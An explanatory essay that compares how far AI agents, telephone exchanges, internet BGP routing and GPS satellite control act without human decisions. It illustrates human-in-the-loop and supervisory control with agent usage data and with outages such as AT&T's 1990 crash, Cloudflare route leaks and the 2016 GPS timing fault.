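# Autonomous decisions by AI agents compared with telecommunications and satellite navigation

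## What it means for a system to decide without a person

Telephone exchanges, internet routers and navigation satellites run day and night without a person deciding what they do in each case. AI agents also act without a person deciding each step. An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and a set of software tools, and that chooses and takes a series of actions towards the goal. Each action, such as running a command or sending a message, is a tool call. People usually consider the telephone network to be under human control, but they disagree about whether AI agents are.

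AI agents and automatic telephone exchanges both act without a person present. When a caller dials a number, an exchange picks a circuit and a phone rings at the other end, and no employee of the telephone company chooses the circuit or knows about the call. If a person's absence at the moment of action put a system outside human control, the telephone network would have been outside it ever since exchanges became automatic. The difference between AI agents and the telephone network must therefore lie in what people decided beforehand, or in what they can still do while the system runs and afterwards.

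### Automation, autonomy and agents

Definitions of automation tend to compare the machine with the worker it replaces. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) quotes a wider definition that also includes work a person could conceivably do. The wider definition suits networks better because, although human operators once connected telephone calls by hand, nobody ever had a job forwarding internet packets. Neither definition covers how the machine selects its action, which is what matters for a comparison with AI agents. Automation is therefore used more narrowly here to mean a machine carrying out a task by rules that people fixed in advance.

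The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written for the US Department of Defense, classes a system as automated, not autonomous, if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, based on its knowledge of the world and its own situation. A telephone exchange cannot do this, but an AI agent that receives a bug report and works out which files to read and what to change can, at least in part. The board also concedes that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense. This is a good reason to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, defined as the extent to which a system selects its own actions during operation without a person's input.

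That definition combines the machine's choosing with the person's absence, and writers on AI agents tend to stress the absence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. This works fairly well for AI agents, since an agent that runs unattended is also choosing its own steps. It would not work for infrastructure, because a telephone exchange runs with almost no user involvement and chooses nothing in the Defense Science Board's sense. The puzzle about the telephone network comes from confusing the absence of a person with a choice by the machine.

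Autonomy is also different from power. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which in an AI agent depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, however rarely anyone checks on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, separates autonomy from capability, meaning how well an agent performs on tests. Someone decides how much supervision a model runs with, and a more capable model does not have to run with less.

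Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of "agent", and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites an older definition, by Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995, which requires four properties: operating without direct human intervention, communicating with other agents, responding to the environment in good time, and taking the initiative towards a goal. A telephone exchange has all but the last, since it works unattended, signals to other exchanges and responds promptly to dialling. Even a thermostat has a goal of a kind, its target temperature, but it has only one way of reaching that goal, which an engineer chose.

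### Three points at which people can decide

A thermostat is the simplest example of where human decisions enter. Its designer decides that it will switch the heating on when the room falls half a degree below the target temperature and off when the room rises half a degree above it. The householder then configures it by choosing where to mount it and setting a target of 20 degrees. After that, the thermostat acts perhaps thirty times a day without human input, unless someone feels cold and turns the dial. Yet anyone who knows the rule, the target and the room temperature can predict what it will do next.

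A telephone exchange works like the thermostat but involves more people. Engineers design the logic that reads the dialled digits, looks up a route, and tries another route or plays a tone if the circuits are full. The telephone company configures the exchange for its city by loading tables that match number ranges to routes. When a call arrives, the only human input is the number, and the caller doesn't choose the circuit. Design and configuration together make up design time, when people set a system's rules. Run time is when the system operates under those rules. In both the thermostat and the exchange, people did nearly all of the deciding at design time.

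People are also active at all three points with an AI agent, but they settle different things. At the design stage, a developer trains a model on data instead of specifying which action follows which input. At configuration, a customer picks the tools, sets the permissions and writes the instructions. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, an agent's autonomy depends on how people set up the system, while its tools determine only which actions are available to it. The same coding agent can stop for approval before every command or carry out a long series of them from a single prompt. Even a careful configuration only limits the agent's choices, and the model still chooses the next command at run time without anyone having specified it in advance.

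European Union law also considers where a system's rules come from. *Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act excludes ordinary software from the legal definition of AI if it runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Act also requires autonomy, but the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) ask for little of it. A system has some independence if it takes input from a person and produces an output that nobody exactly specified. A telephone exchange that turns a dialled number into a circuit would arguably meet that requirement, but it would still fall outside the definition because the Act also requires inference, the capacity to work out from input how to generate outputs.

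A satellite network can use machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, in which case people have not fixed every rule it follows. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless places such a system outside the definition of AI, on the grounds that it performs about as well as established methods and adjusts itself only to compute more efficiently. Those may be sensible grounds for deciding what to regulate, but the network still relies on learned predictions, so the telecommunications side of the comparison involves more than fixed rules.

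### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers have long used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a machine does the work while a person sets goals and limits, watches, and intervenes. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives the person six jobs: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. One version uses two layers of computers. One computer communicates with the person, and one or more others handle the task, often across a delay or a narrow communications link.

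Staff in a telephone company's control centre do all six jobs, as does a programmer using a coding agent. The telephone staff plan routes, load tables, watch for congestion, notice a dead link, redirect traffic and revise the plan afterwards. Under the definition of supervisory control in Sheridan's glossary, the person need only specify subgoals and the computer must automatically strive to implement them. The definition doesn't specify how the computer gets from subgoal to action. Supervisory control therefore describes the person's role, and the term can apply whether the machine follows fixed rules or works out its own means.

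More common terms refer to the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve an action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting, while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. In the case of a thermostat, a householder who is at home and notices the cold is on the loop, and one who is away on holiday is out of it.

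Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the decision. At a telephone company, everyone is out of the loop when the network chooses a circuit for a single call. The control centre is on the loop for the handling of a whole city's traffic over an evening, and an engineer may well have to approve a change to the routing tables before it is made. A claim that a system has "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies which action needs a person's approval.

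Users of AI agents can move between these positions, and Anthropic has measured some of this movement. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which is plausible and matches the move from in the loop to on the loop. However, an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, so the figures don't measure how many mistakes got past users who had stopped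 approving actions and weren't looking.

A person can also approve an action without really deciding on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not sufficient for control. Their example is an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator can block the action, but has too little information, or too few options, for that to count as deciding. An engineer who wrote a good call-routing rule years ago may have had more control over today's calls than this operator has over the next button press.

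### What "at scale" means

People often say that automatic systems decide "at scale", which can mean that they make many decisions, that they make each one quickly, or that many copies run the same rule or model. Each of these creates a different problem for anyone who wants to keep a person involved.

Payment card fraud checks show why the number of decisions and the speed required for each are separate problems. The Defense Science Board reported, from 2015 data, that the US card industry monitored more than 1,200 transactions a second, or over 100 million a day, with automated tools that identified fraud within 10 milliseconds. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each transaction, checking them all would keep 12,000 people busy at every moment, which would be extremely expensive but conceivable. Speed is a harder limit, because hiring more people doesn't make any of them able to react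 within 10 milliseconds. If the answer has to come that fast, people can only set the rule beforehand or review the results later.

The number of copies of a system matters even when each copy decides rarely and slowly. If a manufacturer sells a million thermostats that use the same rule, and the rule mishandles a particular date, a million homes go cold on the same morning. Human telephone operators made mistakes too, but different ones at different times. However, a single correction repairs every copy it can reach, which was not possible with human operators.

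AI agents are slow by the standards of a network. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds. A person can often keep pace with one agent, so speed alone seldom rules out human involvement. The number of steps seems to matter more. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, although experienced users, who grant more independence anyway, may also bring harder tasks. Copies of a single model also work for many customers at once. Because they receive different inputs, a weakness they all share may show up in only some customers' work.

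### Four questions to ask of either kind of system

Since a person's absence settles so little, the comparison between infrastructure and AI agents needs more specific questions.

- Who fixed the choice? For a call, engineers and the telephone company fixed it before the caller dialled. For a tool call, people fixed the goal and the limits, and the model picked the action.
- Can anyone check the behaviour against a specification? A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, against which people can check its behaviour. A technician can test a thermostat by cooling its sensor, and an exchange by dialling test numbers. An instruction to "fix the bug" is a goal, and it leaves open which files the agent may change on the way. The Defense Science Board wanted trustworthiness established at design time and checked again at run time, and an agent with a loose goal makes both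 harder.
- Who can stop it, and at what cost? The FAA's standard requires an automated system to allow manual override. Turning off a thermostat costs a household some warmth, while turning off an exchange cuts off a city's calls, including emergency ones. An agent may be easy to interrupt for the user at the screen and out of reach for everybody else whom its actions affect.
- Who answers for it? Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short essay, lists the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation can alienate people from their work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a "responsibility gap", in which a system causes harm and nobody had enough knowledge or control to take the blame fairly. Their remedy has two conditions, tracking and tracing: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must lead back to a person who understands it.

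## How telecommunications networks route traffic automatically

A telephone switch reserves capacity for the whole call, while an internet router handles each small packet of data separately. One company could own and run an entire long-distance telephone network, whereas the internet joins tens of thousands of networks with different owners.

### One telephone call

AT&T's long-distance network in 1990 is a good example because people documented how it worked after a famous failure that January. Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995) describes 114 computer-operated switches across the United States that together routed over 115 million calls a day.

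When someone in Boston dialled a number in Denver, the local exchange read the digits and handed the call to an AT&T switch. That switch looked up which distant switch served the number and scanned a list of 14 possible routes to it over trunks, the shared lines between switches. Meanwhile, the number travelled over a separate signalling network, which carried messages about calls instead of voices, to check whether the Denver switch could deliver the call. If it could, a computer in the signalling network made a reservation there, the switches tested the connection, and the phone rang. All this took four to six seconds.

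If the trunks on one route were full, the switch could try another route on its list. If the Denver switch was busy, the caller got a busy signal and the first switch released the line. Calls are refused like this because of how telephone networks share their lines, which Geoff Huston, a researcher at the Asia-Pacific internet address registry (APNIC), explains in a podcast (APNIC, 2026). Engineers might divide a line into ten repeating time slots, and each call keeps one slot until the caller hangs up. With ten calls in progress, an eleventh has to take another route or fail.

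The switch therefore had about fifteen options for the Denver call, since it could use any of the 14 routes or refuse the call. It chose among them based on traffic at that moment, but it could not choose an option that engineers had not provided for beforehand.

### How the internet picks a route

Internet routers forward each packet without reserving a path or capacity for it. The packet carries its destination address, and every router along the way looks up that address in a table and sends the packet to the next router. The lookup must be fast because on a line that carries 200 gigabits a second, a 900-byte packet arrives in 36 nanoseconds, and another may follow immediately. Routers therefore need their tables ready before packets arrive. For routes between networks, they build these tables with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

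In BGP, each participating network is called an "autonomous system", a term that has nothing to do with AI. The standard, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), gives the classic definition as a set of routers under a single technical administration. Huston says that "autonomous" here means "independent", because each network makes its own decisions about connecting to the others. The independent party is the company or university that runs the network, and its routers are automated, as a telephone exchange is. APNIC's *A day in the life of BGP* (2025) reports 83,739 of these networks on 8 May 2025.

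A network announces its block of addresses to its neighbours so that traffic can reach it. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number to the front of a list, which records the path. A router that finds its own network's number on the list normally rejects the route, since packets sent that way would loop.

The router's owner also sets an import policy, which determines which announcements the router accepts and how strongly it prefers each one. The router then compares the remaining routes to the same block of addresses. The highest preference wins. If there is a tie, the standard requires the router to apply these tests in order until one route is left:

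1. Keep the routes that pass through the fewest networks.
2. Keep those with the lowest origin code, a label for how the route entered BGP.
3. Among routes from the same neighbouring network, keep the one that the neighbour has marked as its favoured entrance.
4. Keep routes that came directly from another network over those that a router inside the same network relayed.
5. Keep the route with the cheapest internal path to the exit.
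6. Take the route from the router with the lowest identifying number and, if even that is a tie, the lowest address.

The last test ensures that the procedure always selects exactly one route, but it does not measure the route's quality. Manufacturers may program the comparison however they like as long as the results are the same, so a technician can check a router's choice against the written standard.

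### A worked example

A regional internet provider's router might have three routes to a university's addresses. One comes from a customer that pays the provider to carry its traffic. The other two come from larger companies, East and West, which the provider pays.

| Source of the route | Preference set by the owner | Networks on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 200 | 4 |
| East | 100 | 2 |
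| West | 100 | 3 |

The router picks the customer's route, even though it is the longest, because a preference value of 200 is higher than 100 and the router compares path lengths only when preference values are equal. Carriers rank routes this way for commercial reasons. Cloudflare (2024), a company that runs a large network for websites, describes BGP as a business policy engine as well as a routing protocol, and says it is logical for a carrier to give its paying customers' routes a higher preference.

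Now a digger cuts the customer's cable and the route disappears. The router has kept the other announcements, so it can choose an alternative without requesting new ones. East and West tie on preference, so the router puts East's route in its table because the path is shorter. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) explains that the router must also announce its new choice to its neighbours or, if it has no alternative left, announce that it can no longer reach the university.

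The owner's export policy limits which neighbours receive that information. The provider would normally announce East's route to its own customers but not to West. Otherwise West might start sending it traffic for the university, and the provider would carry packets between two much larger companies while paying both of them.

Nobody at the provider did anything when the cable broke, and whoever set the preferences of 200 and 100 may have done so years earlier. Still, anyone could have worked out the result by hand from the table above. The owner could also have made the router use East from the start by giving all three routes a preference of 100.

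### Where people control the network

The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body in which engineers write internet standards, sets the rules that all routers share and is still revising them. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, a draft by Rekhter, Li and colleagues (July 2026), would replace the 2006 standard and three later documents.

Each network's staff write its routing policy, and a small mistake in it can have serious effects. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes one at Cloudflare. Engineers wanted a router in Miami to stop announcing addresses that belonged to a data centre in Bogotá. They deleted the list of those addresses from several rules, and automation software applied the change. Without the list, the rules matched every internal route. The router began to announce routes that Cloudflare had received from other networks, and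 those networks' traffic went to Miami, where it congested Cloudflare's lines and firewall filters dropped some of it.

The router had followed its new policy exactly. Cloudflare's network team began to investigate 15 minutes after the change took effect. Ten minutes later, an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation to keep it from making the same change again. Staff were on the loop for this change, which allowed them to stop the leak after 25 minutes but not to prevent it.

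Operators can reduce such damage by introducing a change in stages. In February 2026 another faulty change at Cloudflare began to withdraw the routes of customers who bring their own addresses to its network. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the change took effect gradually, and that engineers reversed it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of these customers' 4,306 routes. Reversing the change didn't bring all of those routes back. The incident lasted just over six hours, most of it spent restoring settings.

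Telephone companies have also long had people watching the whole network. In 1990, managers at AT&T's operations centre in Bedminster, New Jersey, could see trouble spread from one switch to the next on a wall of 72 screens. AT&T owned all the switches shown there, so its staff could change any of them.

### Nobody controls internet routing as a whole

The internet has no equivalent of Bedminster. Cloudflare could fix its own router in Miami, but it has no authority over anyone else's. In June 2024, another network, Eletronet, announced a route to 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website names. Routers use the most specific route they have for an address, and Eletronet's announcement covered that single address while Cloudflare's covered a block of 256. Several networks accepted Eletronet's route, and the service became unreachable from more than 300 networks in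 70 countries. A second network's mistake made the disruption worse, though few users noticed (under 1% in Britain and Germany, for example).

A system called RPKI helps defend against false announcements by letting the holder of an address block publish a signed record of which network may announce it. According to João in *The Internet Brief #1*, an October 2026 newsletter from the data company IPinfo, RPKI now protects 70% of internet routes, up from 54% a year earlier, though about one in six protected routes still leaves a gap that a hijacker can use. Cloudflare had signed its block well before the 2024 incident, but the signature helps only where other networks check it, and each network decides whether to check.

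APNIC stresses that there is no single authoritative view of the routing table, since the routes visible to each network depend on its position in the internet. It also compares routing to a commons, a shared resource that users can spoil by each pursuing their own interest. If a network splits its addresses into many small blocks to steer traffic onto cheaper lines, every other network's routers have to store the extra routes. No authority forbids this, and the system relies on what APNIC calls enlightened self-interest.

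The resulting behaviour can puzzle even specialists. A single router's choice is easy to predict from its inputs, but APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) says that BGP as a whole "is not a deterministic process". One network's policy may favour a route that another's discourages, and the routers can flip back and forth between equally good arrangements. After a change, routing in the older and larger IPv4 part of the internet typically takes 20 to 50 seconds to settle.

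Huston acknowledges that there is no clear explanation for why the rate of routing updates held steady for years, or why it later rose and then fell. Part of the stability probably comes from routers commonly waiting 27 to 30 seconds between successive announcements about the same addresses, which smooths out rapid back-and-forth changes but slows recovery. The protocol's designers included this delay without being able to foresee a table of a million routes.

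### The AT&T collapse of 15 January 1990

A network can also behave unpredictably when a single company owns all of it. At about 2:30 p.m. on Monday 15 January 1990, some equipment attached to AT&T's New York switch developed a fault. As designed, the switch stopped taking new calls, sent a message about this to the switches it was linked to, and spent four to six seconds resetting the equipment.

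AT&T's 1990 network crash began when a switch that had gone out of service came back. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reproduces an explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave to a trade magazine the month of the crash. Under the old software, a recovering switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. In mid-December 1989, AT&T loaded new software into all 114 switches to speed this up. The recovering switch now started sending calls without that message, and a neighbour took the first call as the sign that the switch was back and updated its records.

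The neighbour was vulnerable for the next few seconds. According to BTW Media's analysis of AT&T's technical report, two call messages arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other during the update could damage the neighbour's data and force its signalling processor to restart. A duplicate processor then took over, but it ran the same program, so another closely spaced pair of messages could bring it down too, leaving the whole switch unable to set up calls. The neighbour then signalled that it was out of service, restarted, and resumed service with a burst of calls that triggered the fault in the next switches. This cycle repeated across the network for hours.

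A widely repeated account traces the fault to a single misplaced instruction. Burke reconstructs the program and argues that a "break" command made it leave a larger block of code than the programmer intended, so it skipped the steps for handling the second message and overwrote data it still needed. BTW Media is more cautious, since the public record doesn't include the actual code. If the account is right, better testing might have caught the mistake. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, an application note for a software-testing tool, claims that tests covering every branch of the program would have revealed it, though the tool's seller has an obvious interest in that claim. AT&T said it had tested the update rigorously and had not foreseen that combination of events.

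The managers in Bedminster saw the failure at once and tried their standard procedures, which didn't work. Restarting switches didn't help because restarts spread the problem. Engineers eventually stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the message load on the processors. They cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m., nine hours after the trouble started. On Tuesday AT&T replaced the update with the earlier program. It then reproduced the fault in a laboratory, corrected it and tested the correction before restoring the backup links.

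About half of the calls attempted on AT&T's network that afternoon and evening failed, as Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*. Estimates of the number of blocked calls range from 50 million, reported by the news agency UPI at the time, to 70 million, in Sterling's *Crashing The System*, part of a book on hackers and the law. No audited count exists. People who couldn't get through presumably dialled again, so there were probably far fewer callers than blocked calls.

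AT&T's switches all had the same fault, and the messages they sent each other triggered it. The backup processors offered little protection because they guarded against hardware failures, and the hardware was mostly working.

### AT&T Mobility's outage of 22 February 2024

Thirty-four years later, AT&T's mobile network failed because of a human mistake and an automatic response to it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, investigated and described the sequence of events in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

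At 2:42 a.m., during routine night maintenance, an employee added misconfigured equipment to the live network to expand its capacity. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody did, and nothing in the system stopped the employee from loading the change anyway. Equipment further along lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed the error on. The network then entered "protect mode", an automatic response that cuts connections to keep a fault from spreading to other systems, and by 2:45 a.m. it had disconnected every phone.

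AT&T's network cut off its customers in those three minutes without anyone deciding to do so at the time, because engineers had designed it to isolate itself under certain conditions. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls, along with more than 25,000 calls to emergency services. Some phones could still reach 911 through another company's towers, but those that connected to an AT&T tower could not.

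Staff took close to two hours to remove the faulty equipment, and restoring full service took at least 12 hours. When the network came back, all the disconnected phones tried to register at once and overloaded the registration systems. Engineers gave priority to FirstNet, the network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, and had its infrastructure running by 5 a.m. Other customers waited while staff restarted congested systems and shut off access to some of them. AT&T had planned for the network entering protect mode but had not prepared for the surge of registrations when it left that mode.

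The FCC attributed every cause to AT&T, including the missing review, the inadequate tests and the lack of any barrier to unapproved changes. Within 48 hours the company had searched its network for other equipment that lacked the same control and begun adding it. It later adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms the review. The investigators referred the case to the FCC's enforcement staff for possible violations. By August 2024 the referral had not led to a penalty, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*. AT&T had, however, just settled over a different outage, which lasted 74 minutes and blocked more than 400 emergency calls.

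That November, the FCC issued a reminder to the whole industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024). It lists practices that could have prevented or limited the outage, such as testing a change in a laboratory that imitates the real network, checking the results afterwards, and having a written plan for undoing the change. All of these practices had existed for almost a decade or longer, so the industry knew how to control such changes, but AT&T didn't do so that night.

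Such accidents still happen. On 13 November 2026 the US aviation regulator halted departures across the country for about four hours. *The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary blamed a router that had flooded the regulator's network during routine telecommunications maintenance, but the regulator said the next day that it had not confirmed the root cause.

### What "controlled" means for a network

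In both AT&T failures, the machines took only actions that engineers had provided for. Switches restarted when they detected damaged data, and the mobile network cut connections when an error spread. When people call a telecommunications network controlled, they largely mean that engineers have limited in advance what each machine can do. These limits didn't prevent either outage, but they made it possible to understand both. AT&T's engineers could trace the 1990 collapse to one update and go back to the earlier program the next day.

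Someone is also accountable for what the machines do. AT&T had to repair its mobile network, explain the failure to a regulator and change its procedures. On the internet, each operator is accountable for its own network. Cloudflare published an account of its mistake in Miami and apologised to the networks it had disrupted, but no company or agency could do the same for the routing system as a whole.

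Operators can write and test the rules each machine follows and still not know for certain how the machines will behave together. AT&T wrote the rules for all 114 of its switches, tested the new software, and ran it through the busy Christmas season without trouble. But it didn't know how the switches would affect one another when one restarted on a Monday afternoon.

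## How people and software control satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) has a single operator, as AT&T's long-distance network did in 1990. The US Space Force, which took over from the Air Force, runs the satellites and the ground stations that keep them accurate. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) counts 31 working satellites in its fiscal 2025 review, *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*.

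A GPS satellite makes fewer decisions than a telephone switch. It broadcasts the same signals, which carry the time and its position, to all users below it and receives nothing back from them. A phone or car combines signals from several satellites to calculate its location, and a person or navigation app then decides where to go. If an app sends a driver down a flooded lane, the app chose that route using the location it got from GPS. Wrong information from the satellites can still cause harm, so controlling GPS mostly means controlling the accuracy of their signals.

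### The control loop

A receiver finds its distance from a satellite by timing the signal, which travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). It needs to know when the signal left and where the satellite was at that moment. Neither stays predictable for long, because the gravity of the Sun and Moon and the pressure of sunlight move satellites away from their expected orbits, and the clocks on board drift. Ground stations therefore monitor the orbits and clocks continuously and send the satellites updated information to broadcast.

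*Control Segment*, a page on the US government's GPS website, and GPS World's *Who runs GPS?* describe how equipment and staff divide this work.

| Step | What happens automatically | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Receivers at 16 monitoring sites track the satellites and pass on their measurements | Run the sites remotely from the master control station in Colorado |
| Estimate | Software works out each satellite's orbit and clock error, and predicts both | Watch the health of the satellites and investigate faults |
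| Upload | One of 11 ground antennas transmits a new message to the satellite | Operate the antennas, and stop uploads if something is wrong |
| Broadcast | The satellite repeats its message to everyone in view | Reposition satellites or take them out of service |
| Find position | The user's receiver does the calculation | Respond to reports from users |

The estimating software is a Kalman filter, which the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes as a method of combining observations with a mathematical model of how a system moves. Suppose the model predicts a satellite's position on its orbit to within 1 metre, and a measurement accurate to within 2 metres puts the satellite 5 metres further along. The filter weights each figure by the inverse square of its uncertainty, so the prediction counts four times as much as the measurement, and the new estimate moves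 a fifth of the way towards the measurement, or 1 metre. The real filter does this for many quantities at once. Nobody knows the result in advance, but engineers fixed the formula when they designed the filter, so this is automation in the sense used here.

The receiver's calculation also follows a fixed formula. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so each satellite gives it an equation of this kind, after it has corrected for the satellite's clock error:

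measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The true distance to each satellite depends on the receiver's three coordinates, and the time is a fourth unknown. Four satellites supply four equations, which the receiver solves for its position and the time together. An uncorrected error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) in one satellite's clock would make the measured distance to that satellite wrong by 300 metres.

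The system is a clear case of supervisory control. A crew of at least ten people runs it around the clock, always with a military officer in command. Most of the crew come from two squadrons, and they must complete a training course before they may operate live satellites.

Ten people can supervise a service with billions of users because the number of users doesn't affect the number of decisions. Each satellite typically gets one upload a day, so the crew handles about 30 uploads a day, however many phones use the signals. A telephone company can't supervise calls this way, because every extra call needs another choice of circuit. A firm that runs a thousand AI agents would face a similar problem, because each agent takes its own series of actions.

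### The timing fault of January 2016

On the night of 25 January 2016, GPS satellites began broadcasting a wrong figure for converting GPS time into civil time. The fullest account is *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, a conference paper from that September by Kovach, Mendicki and other engineers who work on GPS.

GPS keeps its own time, which has run without interruption since January 1980. Civil time (UTC) occasionally gains a leap second to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation, and by 2016 the two were 17 seconds apart. They also differ by a tiny fraction of a second, normally a few nanoseconds. Each satellite broadcasts a small set of numbers that lets a receiver convert one into the other:

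difference = leap seconds + A0 + A1 × (time since the reference time)

A0 is the fractional difference at a stated reference time, and A1 is the rate at which it changes. The specification requires the reference time to be about 70 hours in the future when a satellite first broadcasts the set. In the faulty set, the reference time was midnight at the start of 11 May 2014, more than 20 months in the past. A0 was −13.7 microseconds. A1 was tiny, but a receiver that followed the formula multiplied it by the 625 days since the reference time, which added 0.7 microseconds and brought the total to about −13.0. The correct sets in use that night gave differences of around 2 nanoseconds, thousands of times smaller.

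The Air Force traced the fault to its ground software. In a statement reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016), it linked the error to the removal of the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the constellation. Kovach and colleagues mention only "a rare combination of events".

The first satellite started broadcasting the bad data at 23:26, and routine uploads carried it to others through the night. The crew on duty didn't notice the problem until users complained to the Coast Guard's navigation centre and the GPS operations centre, which passed the reports on. The Air Force said it verified the complaints at 12:49 a.m. in Colorado, or 07:49 UTC. The fifteenth and last satellite to receive the bad data had started broadcasting it three minutes earlier.

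The crew then halted uploads, which protected the remaining satellites, but the 15 that already had the bad numbers continued to broadcast them. The crew needed nearly four more hours to find the cause and get the first correct replacement on the air. Between roughly 11:30 and 13:00, they uploaded to all 15 affected satellites, a rate of 10 an hour. The normal pace is about 1.25 an hour, with 30 satellites each receiving one upload a day. The last affected satellite was broadcasting correct data by 13:11.

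Staff were therefore formally on the loop throughout the episode, but this made no difference for more than eight hours because their own monitoring didn't alert them to the fault. By contrast, AT&T's managers in 1990 saw the trouble at once but didn't know how to stop it.

### Why nobody was four kilometres off course

News reports at the time suggested that the fault could have sent people far off course. iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly* quotes the physicist Richard Easther, who applied the rule that each nanosecond of error can put a position out by up to a foot. By that rule, 13 microseconds could put a position out by just under four kilometres. The arithmetic is right, since light travels about 3.9 kilometres in that time, and an error of that size in one satellite's clock correction would be dangerous.

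However, the wrong number was not used to calculate positions. Receivers do that entirely in GPS time, which was correct throughout. They use the conversion to civil time to display or pass on the time, and to interpret a civil time that someone enters when the receiver starts up. Kovach and colleagues found no effect on positioning or navigation. A ship's GPS would have shown the correct position, but its time stamp could have been wrong by 13 millionths of a second.

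The headline's "satellite failure" is also misleading, as was the BBC's explanation to its listeners. According to Inside GNSS's *BBC, Chronos Report on Lengthy Disruptions Caused by GPS Timing Problem* (2016), the BBC blamed "a rogue GPS satellite" for interruptions to its digital radio. The Air Force was retiring SVN 23, but the bad data came from other satellites, which were correctly transmitting what the ground station had sent them.

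The users affected were those who use GPS as a clock, a small group that includes telephone companies, which need precise time to keep data synchronized across their networks. Charles Curry, who runs the timing company Chronos Technology, said that a network operations centre woke his support manager at two in the morning. RNT Foundation's *GPS Error Caused ’12 hours of problems’ for Companies*, a repost of a BBC report, quotes him as saying that the problems lasted about 12 hours. A later Chronos paper reported two days of disruption, so for some users the problems continued after the error had been corrected in orbit.

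### How a receiver could reject the bad data

The fault didn't affect all clocks that relied on GPS. The Metsähovi Radio Observatory in Finland monitored its atomic clocks with four GPS receivers at one site. *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (2016) reports that three of the receivers jumped by 13.0 microseconds and the fourth did not. All four shared a view of the sky, so the difference probably lay in how each receiver handled the data. Chronos Technology (2016) also recorded receivers that kept good time, and attributed this to their internal integrity checks.

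The published GPS specification contained enough information for such a check. A set of conversion numbers is valid for six days around its reference time, so the faulty set had been valid from 8 to 14 May 2014. A receiver that compared those dates with the current date would have rejected the set, without needing any information about the ground software or the correct values.

The receiver would also have had a correct set to use. Kovach and colleagues checked a one-degree grid of the Earth at 30-second intervals throughout the incident and found that every point always had at least one satellite in view broadcasting a correct set. The specification doesn't say how to choose between several sets, so they proposed a rule: consider only healthy satellites at least 5 degrees above the horizon, ignore any set whose reference time is in the past or more than 72 hours ahead, and take the latest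 of the rest. When they applied this rule to that week's broadcasts, the error never exceeded 2 nanoseconds.

The rule has an acknowledged weakness because it checks only dates, so a set with a plausible date and a wrong A0 would pass. The receiver also has to track several satellites and examine every set they send, which not all receivers do.

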